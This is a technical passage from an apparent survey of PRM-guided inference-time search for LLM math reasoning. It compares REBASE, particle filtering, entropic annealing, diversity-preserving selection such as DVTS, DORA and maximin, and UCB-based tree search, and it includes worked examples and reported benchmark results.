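A search can also use the softmax without drawing at random. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, introduced reward balanced search, or REBASE, which gives every prefix a share of the next round's computation. The search starts with $N$ first steps and a budget of $N$ continuations, and reduces the budget by one whenever a solution is finished. With a remaining budget of $B$, prefix $j$ gets

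$$W_j=\text{Round}\!\left(B\,\frac{\exp(s_j/T_b)}{\sum_k\exp(s_k/T_b)}\right)$$

continuations, where the "balance temperature" $T_b$ is a selection temperature.

If the eight candidates from the counting example share a budget of eight continuations, a balance temperature of 0.1 gives four to the wrong step scored 0.84, two to the wrong step scored 0.79, and one each to the correct steps scored 0.74 and 0.66. The last-digit argument stays in the search, but the double count still gets most of the budget. At a balance temperature of 1, every candidate gets one continuation, so the PRM has no influence on that round.

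There are usually about as many continuations as prefixes, so the average share is about one continuation, and any prefix with less than half of that is rounded down to zero. Rounding therefore deletes a badly undervalued prefix, whereas a random draw would occasionally keep it.

Wu and colleagues compared REBASE with independent sampling on MATH500, using a 34-billion-parameter PRM and a vote weighted by the PRM's scores. With a Mistral 7B generator, REBASE reached 45.0% accuracy from 32 solutions, while sampling reached 42.8% from 256 solutions and used 6.4 times as much compute. With a 34B Llemma generator, REBASE reached 49.2% from 32 solutions and sampling reached 46.7% from 64. REBASE gained most on difficulty levels 3 to 5, and the methods were about equal on the two easiest levels.

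These results compare the search with independent sampling, so they show that the search was worth the compute, but not that soft allocation was the reason. *ETS* (2025) makes the more relevant comparison with standard beam search, and describes REBASE's paths as more diverse and its accuracy as higher for the same budget. A recent variant, *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026), reduces the budget where uncertainty among a prefix's continuations is low and also drops the low-ranked continuations there, so it saves compute by exploring less.

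### Particle filtering

Particle filtering is an older statistical method for tracking something uncertain with a pool of weighted guesses, called particles. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, applied it to reasoning by treating each prefix as a particle. The search begins with $N$ prefixes and repeats three operations:

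1. **Extend.** The generator adds one step to each unfinished prefix.
2. **Weight.** The PRM scores every prefix, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. **Resample.** The search draws $N$ prefixes from the pool with replacement. It may copy a high scorer several times, and a low scorer may disappear.

The cycle ends when every solution is finished. The generator writes about as much text as it would for $N$ independent solutions because it proposes only one continuation per particle.

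Puri and colleagues argue that searching for the highest score is very sensitive to the PRM's errors, while sampling prefixes according to their scores relies only partly on each score. With a budget of 64, their method, particle filtering, solved 59.6% of MATH500 with a 1B Llama generator. Best-of-N solved 46.6%, and DVTS, which runs several beam searches side by side, solved 52.8%. With a 7B Qwen generator trained for mathematics, the figures were 87.0%, 83.0% and 85.4%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, particle filtering solved 3, 5, 7 and 7 with four generators, and DVTS solved 2, 4, 5 and 6.

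A method can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some problems. To check for this, *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares particle filtering with best-of-N on each MATH500 problem, running each method 100 times with 32 particles or samples. Particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems.

Puri and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 on 100 MATH problems, with up to 32 particles. Accuracy changed very little between 0.4 and 1.0. The test used only one small generator, and coverage can change without affecting accuracy, but the result gives little reason to expect that raising the temperature alone would recover rare solutions in a guided search.

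### From scores to weights

How strongly particle filtering favours high scores depends on what goes into the softmax. Puri and colleagues' published formula and algorithm use the raw score, which they treat as a probability. A prefix scored 0.9 is then 1.8 times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0.3, and no prefix can be more than about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as another. If the softmax took the logarithms of the scores, the weights would be proportional to the scores, and the ratio between the same two prefixes would be 3. With logits, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, it would be 21.

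This preference is mild in one round, but it compounds because the search resamples after every step. Suppose a PRM scores an unusual method 0.1 lower than an equally good familiar one at each of ten steps. Even with raw scores, the unusual method's expected share of the pool falls by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the familiar one's.

Golowich and colleagues avoid much of this build-up by weighting each prefix by its new score divided by its previous one. If one method scores 0.7 at each of ten steps and another scores 0.8, the difference counts once, as a factor of 1.14. Weights proportional to the score would count it ten times, for a factor of 3.8. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the probability that the latest step is correct. But a score that predicts eventual success already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying counts the same evidence repeatedly.

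Resampling can eliminate a rare correct prefix by chance, even when the PRM scores it fairly. If eight prefixes have equal weights, eight independent draws will miss any given prefix 34% of the time. In a large pool, a single prefix has only about a 16% chance of still having descendants after ten such rounds.

Systematic resampling reduces this loss. It lays the weights end to end from 0 to 1 and places $N$ evenly spaced markers along the line, using one random number to set their position. A prefix of weight $w$ gets $Nw$ copies, rounded up or down, so if all $N$ prefixes have equal weights, each survives exactly once.

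Golowich and colleagues prove a limit on how far the finished pool can depart from the ideal, in which correct solutions appear in the proportions in which the generator writes them. For solutions of $H$ steps, they show that

$$\text{error}\le\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(H+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sqrt{D_h}\right)$$

where $D_h$ measures how much the PRM's errors distort the pool at step $h$. $C$ is the largest factor by which a single step can raise the chance of success. If only one next step in twenty works, and it then always leads to the answer, that step raises the chance from 5% to 100%, so $C$ is at least 20. The guarantee therefore requires more particles when success depends on a rare step, even if the PRM is perfect. It is also very cautious. With ten steps, a perfect PRM and $C=2$, it takes 20,000 particles to guarantee an error below 0.1.

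### Entropic annealing

In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that particle filtering often settles on a few prefixes too early. On 128 MATH500 problems, they compared the PRM's scores for partial solutions of 1,000 tokens with the measured chance of finishing correctly, and found that the scores were too high. They attribute the loss of variety to this overconfidence.

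The pool collapses when early scores differ by more than the evidence justifies. High scores alone can't cause this. If two prefixes have true chances of success of 0.2 and 0.1, proportional weights should favour the better one two to one. If the PRM scores them 0.9 and 0.8, the ratio is only 1.125, so the inflated scores make selection more even.

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

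$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i^2}$$

It equals $N$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if one prefix has all the weight. When it falls below half of $N$, the researchers' method, entropic annealing, raises the selection temperature to

$$T_{\text{select}}=\max\left(1,\;\frac{N}{\text{ESS}}\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\right)$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. They use this only in the first half of the search, with systematic resampling throughout.

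Suppose four prefixes have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 a tenth of the way through the search. The squared weights add up to 0.52, so the effective sample size is 1.92. The temperature is then $(4/1.92)\times 0.9$, or about 1.87. Raising each weight to the power $1/1.87$ and rescaling reduces the top weight to 0.49 and raises the others to 0.17. This increases the effective sample size to 3.1, and under systematic resampling each of the three weaker prefixes has a 69% chance of survival instead of 40%.

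The algorithm of Giannone and colleagues takes the logarithm of each score, which makes the initial weights proportional to the scores. The formula that Puri and colleagues publish uses the raw scores instead. With scores between 0 and 1, that formula can't give an effective sample size below 79% of $N$, so annealing would never start.

*Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses the effective sample size differently, resampling only when it falls below a threshold. This avoids needlessly losing texts at random while the weights are still fairly even. Since resampling makes the pool less varied, the method also proposes changes to the surviving texts and accepts each change with a calculated probability.

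### Looking one step ahead

Giannone and colleagues add a second method for prefixes whose value becomes clear only later. For each prefix, the generator writes one trial step and the PRM scores the result. The search multiplies the prefix's weight by this score, rescales the weights and discards the trial step before resampling.

Suppose the four prefixes have annealed weights of 0.49, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17. The trial step scores 0.9 for one of the weaker prefixes and 0.3 for the other three. The weaker prefix's weight rises to 0.38, ahead of the former leader's 0.36. An odd opening can gain weight this way if its purpose becomes clear in the next step, but not if that takes three more steps.

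Golowich and colleagues prove that a method that never uses later scores needs more particles as solutions get longer, even if every score is within a constant factor of the true value. This is a theoretical reason to look ahead, but it matters little in practice because their lower bound grows very slowly and is still below one particle for a solution of a thousand steps.

### Results on AIME

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two years of the AIME competition, with plain particle filtering before the slash and entropic annealing after it. One problem corresponds to 3.3 percentage points.

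| Test and generator | 2 particles | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 / 3 | 6 / 3 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 20 | 13 / 20 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5 7B | 16 / 13 | 20 / 16 | 16 / 20 | 26 / 26 | 30 / 30 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 10 | 4 / 10 | 11 / 13 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5 7B | 16 / 20 | 20 / 23 | 16 / 23 | 23 / 26 | 20 / 33 |

Annealing wins in 12 of the 20 settings, ties in 3 and loses in 5, all of them with two or four particles. On average, it is about one point behind with two or four particles and about five points ahead with eight or more. Giannone and colleagues say the opposite, that the advantage is greatest on small budgets and shrinks as the number of particles grows.

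Averaged over the five budgets, plain particle filtering with the Qwen3 1.7B model solved 18.6% of AIME 2025, annealing solved 20.8%, and annealing with look-ahead solved 23.0%. With the Qwen3 0.6B model on AIME 2024, annealing alone did slightly worse than plain particle filtering (11.4% against 12.2%), but adding look-ahead raised the figure to 13.5%.

Exploration also requires a higher limit on solution length. With the 1.7B model on AIME 2025 and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, annealing scored 18.9% and plain particle filtering 20.0%. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, annealing scored 38.9%, plain particle filtering 26.6% and best-of-N 28.8%.

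Comparing methods by their number of particles ignores differences in running time. With 32 particles and the 1.5B generator on AIME 2024, the average time per problem was 117 seconds for best-of-N, 198 for particle filtering, 272 for annealing and 304 with look-ahead. Best-of-N could therefore have generated more than twice as many solutions in the time that annealing took.

### What flatter weights cannot fix

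Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce the effects of overconfidence but can't correct a consistently inaccurate signal. Annealing brings the weights closer together without changing their order. If a PRM always undervalues a certain approach, prefixes that use it survive more often under annealing, but they still get fewer copies than equally good prefixes that use familiar approaches. The full penalty applies again once annealing stops halfway through.

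Flattening the weights also makes wrong prefixes more likely to be resampled. On ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the weights favoured high scores, and sharper weights often led to higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper weights removed wrong prefixes more effectively, at the risk of missing some kinds of correct solution. They measured the accuracy of one randomly chosen final particle, which rises with the share of correct particles in the pool. Flatter weights might have done better on coverage, which needs only one correct solution.

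The effective sample size can also overstate variety, because it depends only on the weights. If all eight prefixes in a pool share an opening and have equal scores, the effective sample size is still eight. Annealing would not start, even though the search had already lost every other approach. Kernel-based selection compares the prefixes themselves and penalises similar ones.

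## Keeping candidates that differ from one another

Prefixes that extend the same parent share every step except the latest, so they also share any earlier mistake, and the PRM is likely to misjudge them all in the same direction. In the counting example, both surviving steps extended prefix A and contained the same double count.

*Every Rollout Counts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a search should spread its budget. In a simple version of the argument, the PRM scores two prefixes 0.5 and 0.4, and the search has budget for two more continuations. If each score is the exact chance that a continuation succeeds, both continuations should go to the better prefix, which gives a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with 70% for one continuation each. Suppose instead that each score is the probability that the prefix is sound, and that a sound prefix always leads to the right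 answer while an unsound one never does. Continuing the better prefix twice then gives a 50% chance of success, compared with 70% for continuing each prefix once. But if the two prefixes are near copies, they are sound or unsound together, and splitting the budget gains almost nothing.

Beams lose variety even when the scores contain no information. Suppose a search keeps four prefixes, extends each four times and picks four of the sixteen results at random. A given pair of survivors has the same parent with probability 3/15, or 20%. After ten steps, a given pair has an 89% chance of descending from the same original prefix. Selection by score speeds up this loss if siblings get similar scores.

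### Independent subtrees

In Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024), Beeching, Tunstall and Rush noticed that PRM-guided beam search could expand the whole tree from a single high-scoring step. To prevent this, diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) splits a budget of $N$ into $N/M$ subtrees and compares candidates only within each subtree. In each one, the search generates $M$ steps, keeps the one with the highest PRM score, generates $M$ continuations of it and repeats.

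In the counting example, prefixes A and B would be in separate subtrees, so DVTS would keep both A's wrong step, scored 0.84, and B's correct last-digit step, scored 0.74. The search could then reach the answer 40, but the PRM would still have to give it a higher final score than the answer 30.

Whether separation helps depends on how the PRM's errors are distributed. In the earlier case, one of eight prefixes is viable and has an advantage of one noise unit. If the errors are independent, a beam that keeps two of the eight loses the viable prefix 41% of the time. DVTS with two subtrees of four loses it 45% of the time, because the viable prefix has to score highest among its own four. If instead the viable prefix always outscores its siblings, and the four candidates in the other subtree share a mistake and a scoring error, those four fill both places in the beam 24% of the time. DVTS keeps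 only one of them, so it always keeps the viable prefix.

DVTS runs many narrow searches side by side. If each has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of 16 will succeed 56% of the time, and at least one of 64 will succeed 96% of the time. This may be why Hugging Face, testing budgets of up to 256 generations per problem, found that beam search did better on small budgets and DVTS on large ones. DVTS's gains on large budgets came on easy and medium problems. Beam search had tended to do worse than best-of-N on the easy ones.

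DVTS did less well in a later test by Wang and colleagues, who compared the methods on MATH500 with a 1B Llama generator, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a budget of 256. It reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for beam search and 67.4% for REBASE, which allocates the budget by score. DVTS was the fastest of the three, but it can't move computation from a subtree that has gone wrong to one that looks promising.

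Separate subtrees may also use the same method. If the generator opens with a certain method nine times in ten, most subtrees will too. An unusual opening must still outscore its siblings. Suppose one opening in eight is unusual and the PRM always ranks it below the routine ones. A subtree with four openings then keeps an unusual one only if all four are unusual, which happens about once in 4,000 subtrees.

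### Penalties for shared words

Other methods compare the candidates directly. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, worked on image captions and translation, where beam search on a model's own probabilities tends to produce near-identical sentences. Their method divides the beam into groups and deals with the groups in order at each token. In its simplest form, a later group ranks its options by

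$$\log P(\text{text so far})-\lambda c$$

where $c$ is the number of times earlier groups have chosen the same token at that position, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two earlier groups have used a word and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the search treats the word as 37% as probable as it really is. Values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked for most tasks, but very strong penalties produced ungrammatical text.

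*Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) instead chooses the whole beam at once, by maximising the determinant of a matrix of scores and similarities. For two candidates of quality $a$ and $b$ with similarity $k$, the determinant can be $ab(1-k^2)$. The pair then keeps about 8% of the value $ab$ when the similarity is 0.96, and 96% when it is 0.2. The paper tested the idea on translation, measuring similarity by shared word sequences.

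*Guided by Gut* (Ghasemabadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of DVTS without a PRM. It scores each reasoning step by the generator's average confidence in its tokens plus a bonus for novelty, the share of tokens that the search has not already explored. With a 1.5B reasoning model and 32 solutions, it solved 66.7% of AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for a majority vote. With 64 solutions, both reached 66.7%. The researchers had also retrained the model to make its confidence more reliable, so these figures don't isolate the effect of novelty.

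Overlap in wording is a poor measure of whether two steps use the same method. In the example, "So 50 + 20 = 70 numbers are excluded" and "Removing both groups leaves 100 − 70 = 30" both double-count, but they share only the number 70 and an equals sign, so a penalty on shared words would treat them as very different. But the correct step "The last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9" starts with the same five words as the wrong step "The last digit must be odd, so five digits are allowed".

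### Correcting the budget for near-duplicates

REBASE gives every prefix its own share of the budget, so it favours approaches that more prefixes use. If ten prefixes have the same score and nine of them use one approach, that approach gets 90% of the budget. Wang and colleagues argue that the common approach and the tenth prefix's approach should each get half. Their method, direction-oriented resource allocation (DORA), reduces the weight of any prefix that has near-duplicates in the pool.

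DORA uses a separate embedding model, which turns each prefix into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists gives the similarity $S_{ij}$, which is 1 for identical texts. The uniqueness of prefix $i$ is then

$$\gamma_i=\frac{\exp(S_{ii}/T_s)}{\sum_j\exp(S_{ij}/T_s)}$$

and its share of the budget is proportional to $w_i\gamma_i$, where $w_i$ is its weight under REBASE.

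Suppose three prefixes have equal scores, the first two are identical, and the third has a similarity of 0.8 to both. With $T_s=0.1$, the uniqueness values are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.79, and the third prefix gets 46% of the budget instead of 33%. With $T_s=1$, the third prefix's share is only 35%, so the correction depends heavily on $T_s$.

Wang and colleagues prove that DORA gives the optimal allocation if prefixes fall into distinct groups whose members all have the same PRM score. They treat the number of prefixes in a group as irrelevant to whether the group's approach is right. But majority voting works because common answers are often correct, and a generator may produce the same method repeatedly because it suits the problem.

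DORA and REBASE differ only in the correction for duplicates, so comparing them isolates its effect. On MATH500 with the 1B generator, DORA reached 68.7% with a budget of 64, compared with 67.4% for REBASE with a budget of 256. DORA used about 3.5 times less compute, including the embedding model, which accounted for a quarter of its total. Its lead grew with the budget and was largest on difficulty levels 3 to 5. These results suggest that duplicates waste computation, at least with one PRM and generators of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They don't show whether the extra solutions used unusual methods.

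### Training the generator to vary

Selection can keep only the candidates that the generator proposes, so Younsi, Abubaker and colleagues (2025) retrained the generator as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, in *Accurate and Diverse LLM Mathematical Reasoning via Automated PRM-Guided GFlowNets*. A GFlowNet learns to produce each result with a probability proportional to its reward. If two solutions have rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, it should write the first twice as often as the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it tends toward writing only the first.

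The reward $R$ is the product of the PRM's step scores. For any two points $s_i$ and $s_j$ in a solution, with $s_j$ the later one, training pushes the generator toward the condition

$$\frac{P(\text{continue from }s_i\text{ to }s_j\text{ and stop})}{P(\text{stop at }s_i)}=\frac{R(s_j)}{R(s_i)}$$

A 3B Llama model solved 14.46% of level 5 MATH problems before training and 17.05% after it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 15.32% with the same PRM. An 8B model solved 17.96% before training, 18.67% after it and 18.44% with PPO. For the 3B model, the average similarity between reasoning steps, measured with an embedding model, fell only from 0.80 to 0.78, while PPO raised it to 0.82. Because similarity fell so little, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from greater variety.

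GFlowNet training can also build the PRM's bias into the generator. If the PRM gives a method half the reward it should, the generator learns to use that method half as often. Because the reward applies to each solution separately, a method that the generator can word in many ways gets more total probability. DORA is meant to correct this problem during search.

Younsi and colleagues also report that their PRM scored different valid approaches to the same problem within 0.1 of each other. This is evidence against a severe bias toward standard methods, but they don't say how many problems they tested or how familiar each approach was. A difference of 0.1 can also decide which prefixes survive, since the last-digit step lost its place by only 0.05.

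### Maximin selection

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan derive a penalty for similarity from the PRM's possible errors. Their extreme-value argument assumed that random errors were independent, and this second part of the paper deals with errors that similar prefixes share. The search chooses a set of $m$ prefixes that maximises

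$$J(q)=\sum_i q_is_i-B\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j q_iq_jK_{ij}}$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the search keeps prefix $i$ and 0 otherwise, $s_i$ is its PRM score, $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes, and $B$ sets how large the PRM's errors might be. With $B=0$, this is ordinary beam search.

A formula called a kernel supplies the similarities. It starts from the PRM's last hidden state, the list of numbers that the PRM computes for a prefix just before it outputs a score. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between two such lists, then

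$$d_{ij}^2=2-2\cos\theta_{ij},\qquad K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\,\text{median}(d^2)}\right)$$

Identical prefixes have a similarity of 1, and a pair at the median distance always has a similarity of 0.61. Similarity is therefore relative to the pool, so if all the candidates are near copies, the kernel magnifies their small differences.

The proof starts from the assumption that similar prefixes have similar errors. Write the true value of prefix $i$ as $s_i+e_i$. The assumption, stated through the kernel, implies that no single error is larger than $B$ and that

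$$|e_i-e_j|\le B\sqrt{2-2K_{ij}}$$

At a similarity of 0.96, two errors can differ by at most $0.28B$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors, the errors in a chosen set can add up to at most $B\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j q_iq_jK_{ij}}$, and some pattern of errors reaches this limit. $J$ is therefore the lowest total true value that the set could have. The search picks the set for which this minimum is highest, which is why Joo and Klabjan call the method maximin.

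For two prefixes, the penalty is $B\sqrt{2+2K}$. It rises from $1.41B$ if they are completely different to $2B$ if they are identical.

### Two near copies and one alternative

Take three candidates from the counting example, the two double-counting steps scored 0.84 and 0.79 and the last-digit step scored 0.74. Suppose that the first two have a similarity of 0.96, that each has a similarity of 0.2 to the third, and that the search keeps two. With $B=0.3$, the three possible choices compare as follows:

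| Scores of the two kept steps | Total score | Penalty | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 and 0.79 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| 0.84 and 0.74 | 1.58 | 0.46 | 1.12 |
| 0.79 and 0.74 | 1.53 | 0.46 | 1.07 |

Maximin selection keeps one double-counting step and the last-digit step. It makes the same choice for any $B$ above about 0.12, and below that it keeps the two copies. With $B=0.3$, it keeps the last-digit step if that step scores at most 0.13 below the one it replaces. If the PRM undervalued the last-digit method by more than that, the search would still drop it.

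Joo and Klabjan prove a general version for a beam of $w$ prefixes that are all non-viable. Suppose the beam's lowest scorer has a similarity of at least $\alpha$ to the others, while the best viable prefix outside the beam has a similarity of at most $\beta$ to them. If the lowest scorer's lead over the viable prefix is less than

$$B\,\frac{w-1}{w}(\alpha-\beta)$$

then exchanging the two raises $J$. The all-wrong beam is therefore not the best choice under $J$, but another all-wrong beam might be. The same algebra would also replace a viable prefix with a wrong one if the wrong one were sufficiently different.

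Checking every possible set is impractical, since there are about $4.9\times10^{14}$ ways to keep 16 of 64 candidates. The algorithm builds sets by adding one prefix at a time, choosing at random among the best additions, and then swaps single prefixes where that improves the set. With a budget of 16, this added 0.27% to the running time.

### Results on four test sets

Joo and Klabjan tested the method with a 1.5B Skywork PRM and two small generators, a 1.5B Qwen model and Phi-3.5-mini. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ordinary PRM-guided beam search before the slash and maximin selection after it. The last column averages the relative gains across the four test sets.

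| Generator and budget | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 87.4 / 88.9 | 72.4 / 76.8 | 8.9 / 16.7 | 13.3 / 15.6 | 28% |
| Qwen, 64 | 87.5 / 89.3 | 76.6 / 78.8 | 15.6 / 16.7 | 17.8 / 17.8 | 3% |
| Phi, 16 | 88.9 / 89.8 | 63.2 / 63.8 | 4.4 / 8.9 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 26% |
| Phi, 64 | 91.4 / 91.2 | 66.4 / 70.2 | 7.8 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 7.8 | 9% |

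On MATH-500 with a budget of 64, maximin selection solved 11 more problems with the Qwen generator and 19 more with Phi. It also beat best-of-N on this set in all four settings, by 0.4 to 4.4 points.

The paper reports an average improvement of 17–35%, but its table does not reproduce that figure. The improvement is relative, so low accuracy on AIME inflates it. Going from 4.4% to 8.9% on AIME 2024 counts as a 102% gain, but it means solving about 2.7 problems out of 30 instead of 1.3. The average gain over all sixteen comparisons is about two percentage points. The text also reports that Phi rises from 6.7% to 13.3% on AIME 2024 with a budget of 64, while the table lists 7.8% and 8.9%. The paper claims that maximin selection outperformed every baseline in 14 of 16 settings, but four of those 14 are ties.

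Maximin selection was much less sensitive than ordinary beam search to noise added to the PRM's scores. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, maximin selection's accuracy on 100 problems fell by 5.4% of its original value, compared with 16.9% for beam search. One likely reason is that the method sets $B$ according to how much the step scores vary within a solution. Added noise makes them vary more, so the search relies less on scores and more on differences between prefixes.

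This rule for $B$ substitutes for a quantity that cannot be calculated during a search because it depends on the true values. The worst-case guarantee therefore holds only if the rule makes $B$ large enough. On the same 100 problems, fixing $B$ at 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 gave accuracies of 71%, 78%, 77% and 74%, and the adaptive rule gave 79%. Measuring plain distance between hidden states instead of the angle reduced accuracy from 79% to 74%, so the benefit depends on the similarity measure.

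### Small differences that matter

The assumption that similar prefixes have similar errors is least plausible for small slips. Suppose two prefixes differ only by a minus sign, which makes one right (true value 1) and the other wrong (true value 0). Their similarity is 0.96, and the PRM gives them the same score. Their errors then differ by 1, which is consistent with the assumption only if $B$ is at least 3.5. With a $B$ that large, the search would almost ignore the PRM's scores. With a small $B$, the search would treat the two prefixes as redundant, and if the wrong one scored slightly higher, it might discard the right one to make room for another candidate.

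The PRM's hidden states may also be a poor measure of whether two methods differ. If the PRM didn't learn to distinguish two unfamiliar methods during training, their hidden states may be close together, and maximin selection may keep only one. Hidden states may also differ because of layout or length. Joo and Klabjan did not check whether distance between hidden states corresponds to a difference in method. DORA's embedding model is trained separately from the PRM, but it measures general text similarity and could also miss a mathematical distinction.

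Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying the method itself in *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*. One model writes four short outlines for a problem in a single pass, and a reasoning model then writes a solution from each. The system uses no PRM, and the test measures coverage. With 64 solutions per problem from a 1.7B model, ordinary sampling covered 48 of the 90 problems from three years of AIME. Outlines from an untrained planner raised this to 52, and those from a planner trained to increase coverage raised it to 56.

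Spreading attempts over different methods can't by itself explain these gains. If each attempt kept the same chance of success, a group of four would do best if no two attempts ever succeeded together. Even then, sixteen such groups would raise the chance of solving a problem by at most 1.3 percentage points over 64 independent attempts. The gains were 4 and 9 points, so the outlines must have made success more likely on some problems that the model rarely solved without them.

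Wu, Bai and colleagues had another language model group the solutions by approach, which tests variety better than counting shared words. The untrained planner produced the most varied solutions overall. The trained planner had more variety among its correct solutions and higher coverage, so overall variety was not the best target.

A prefix kept in the beam because it differs from the others may just contain a different mistake. When most candidates are right, an unusual one is probably wrong and keeping it wastes computation, but it may be the only viable prefix when most candidates share a misconception. One of Joo and Klabjan's baselines does the opposite of maximin selection by adding a bonus to best-of-N for finished solutions that resemble the others. The bonus improved accuracy slightly in all four settings on GSM8K, where most solutions are right. On AIME, it helped in one of the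 eight settings, hurt in two and made no difference in the other five. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that preserving unusual candidates is more useful on problems that the generator usually gets wrong.

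## UCB-style selection and bonuses for uncertainty

An upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated value, so a branch with a mediocre score and few visits can beat one with a good score and many visits. Methods that preserve diversity instead compare candidates with one another.

### The bandit problem

The UCB rule comes from a problem about slot machines. A gambler wants to earn as much as possible over many pulls on several machines, each of which pays a random amount between 0 and 1 with an unknown average. A gambler who always chooses the machine with the best average so far might never return to a good machine whose first few payouts were low.

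Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading a small sample can be. The average of $n$ independent payouts falls more than $u$ below the true average with probability at most $\exp(-2nu^2)$. After $t$ pulls in total, the gambler can set this probability to $t^{-4}$ and solve for $u$, which gives $u=\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$. The rule UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, picks the machine with the highest value of

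$$\text{average payout}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

After 100 pulls, the bonus is 1.52 for a machine that the gambler has tried 4 times and 0.43 for one tried 50 times.

This optimism corrects itself. If the machine is as good as the gambler hoped, the gambler gains by pulling it; otherwise, its observed average falls and its bonus shrinks. Over a long run of $T$ pulls, a machine whose true average payout is $\Delta$ below the best is pulled only about $2\ln T/\Delta^2$ times. The correction works because the payouts are exactly what the gambler wants, whereas a PRM's scores only estimate whether a solution is right.

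### One selection in a search tree

UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", treats the choice among the next steps of a prefix as a small bandit problem. Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced it in 2006. At each prefix, the search picks the next step with the highest value of

$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the average score of the solutions that the search has reached through that step, $n$ is the number of visits to the step, $N$ is the number of visits to the prefix, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) uses a typical setting, with $c=\sqrt2$ and an infinite value for unvisited steps, so that the search tries each one at least once.

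PUCT, the variant that AlphaGo made famous, multiplies the bonus by a prior probability $P$. In a language-model search, $P$ can be the probability that the generator gives to the step:

$$Q+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n}$$

Suppose a search on the counting problem has visited the opening prefix 20 times. The numbers are again invented, and both rules use $c=\sqrt2$.

| Next step | Average score | Visits | Generator's probability | UCT value | PUCT value |
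|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two counts | 0.80 | 12 | 60% | 1.51 | 1.09 |
| Look for an overlap | 0.70 | 6 | 35% | 1.70 | 1.02 |
| Look at last digits | 0.55 | 2 | 5% | 2.28 | 0.66 |

UCT returns to the last-digit step, as it would for any $c$ above about 0.35. PUCT continues with the most common step. If the averages stayed the same, PUCT would not return to the last-digit step until the prefix had about 190 visits.

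PUCT can disfavour rare steps even if the PRM scores them fairly. The generator's preferences count twice, because a rare step seldom becomes a candidate and gets a small bonus when it does. An unvisited step has a finite PUCT value, so the search might never try it. Long steps have a further disadvantage if $P$ is the raw probability of the text. Thirty tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of about 4%, and sixty have about 0.2%.

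A prior helps when it is accurate. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) compared search rules for choosing and tuning machine-learning algorithms on ten datasets. PUCT, which uses a prior, had an average rank of 1.65, ahead of UCT at 2.90. The paper attributes the difference to UCT using evaluations on clearly weak branches. In reasoning, the generator's probabilities may be just as useful as a prior on ordinary problems, but they are least useful where the generator rarely writes a step that works.

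### Monte Carlo tree search

UCT is the selection rule inside Monte Carlo tree search. An early application to language models is Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. For a mathematics problem, each action in RAP is a subquestion, and the same language model answers it to produce the next state. The search repeats four phases:

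1. **Selection.** Starting from the problem statement, the search follows the branch with the highest UCT value at each level until it reaches a leaf, a prefix that it has not yet extended.
2. **Expansion.** The language model proposes several subquestions and answers them, which adds new children to the leaf.
3. **Simulation.** The search continues from there to a finished solution. At each step, RAP generates a few candidates and follows the one with the highest immediate reward.
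4. **Backpropagation.** The search uses the rewards along the path to update the value of every step on it, so the next selection starts from better estimates.

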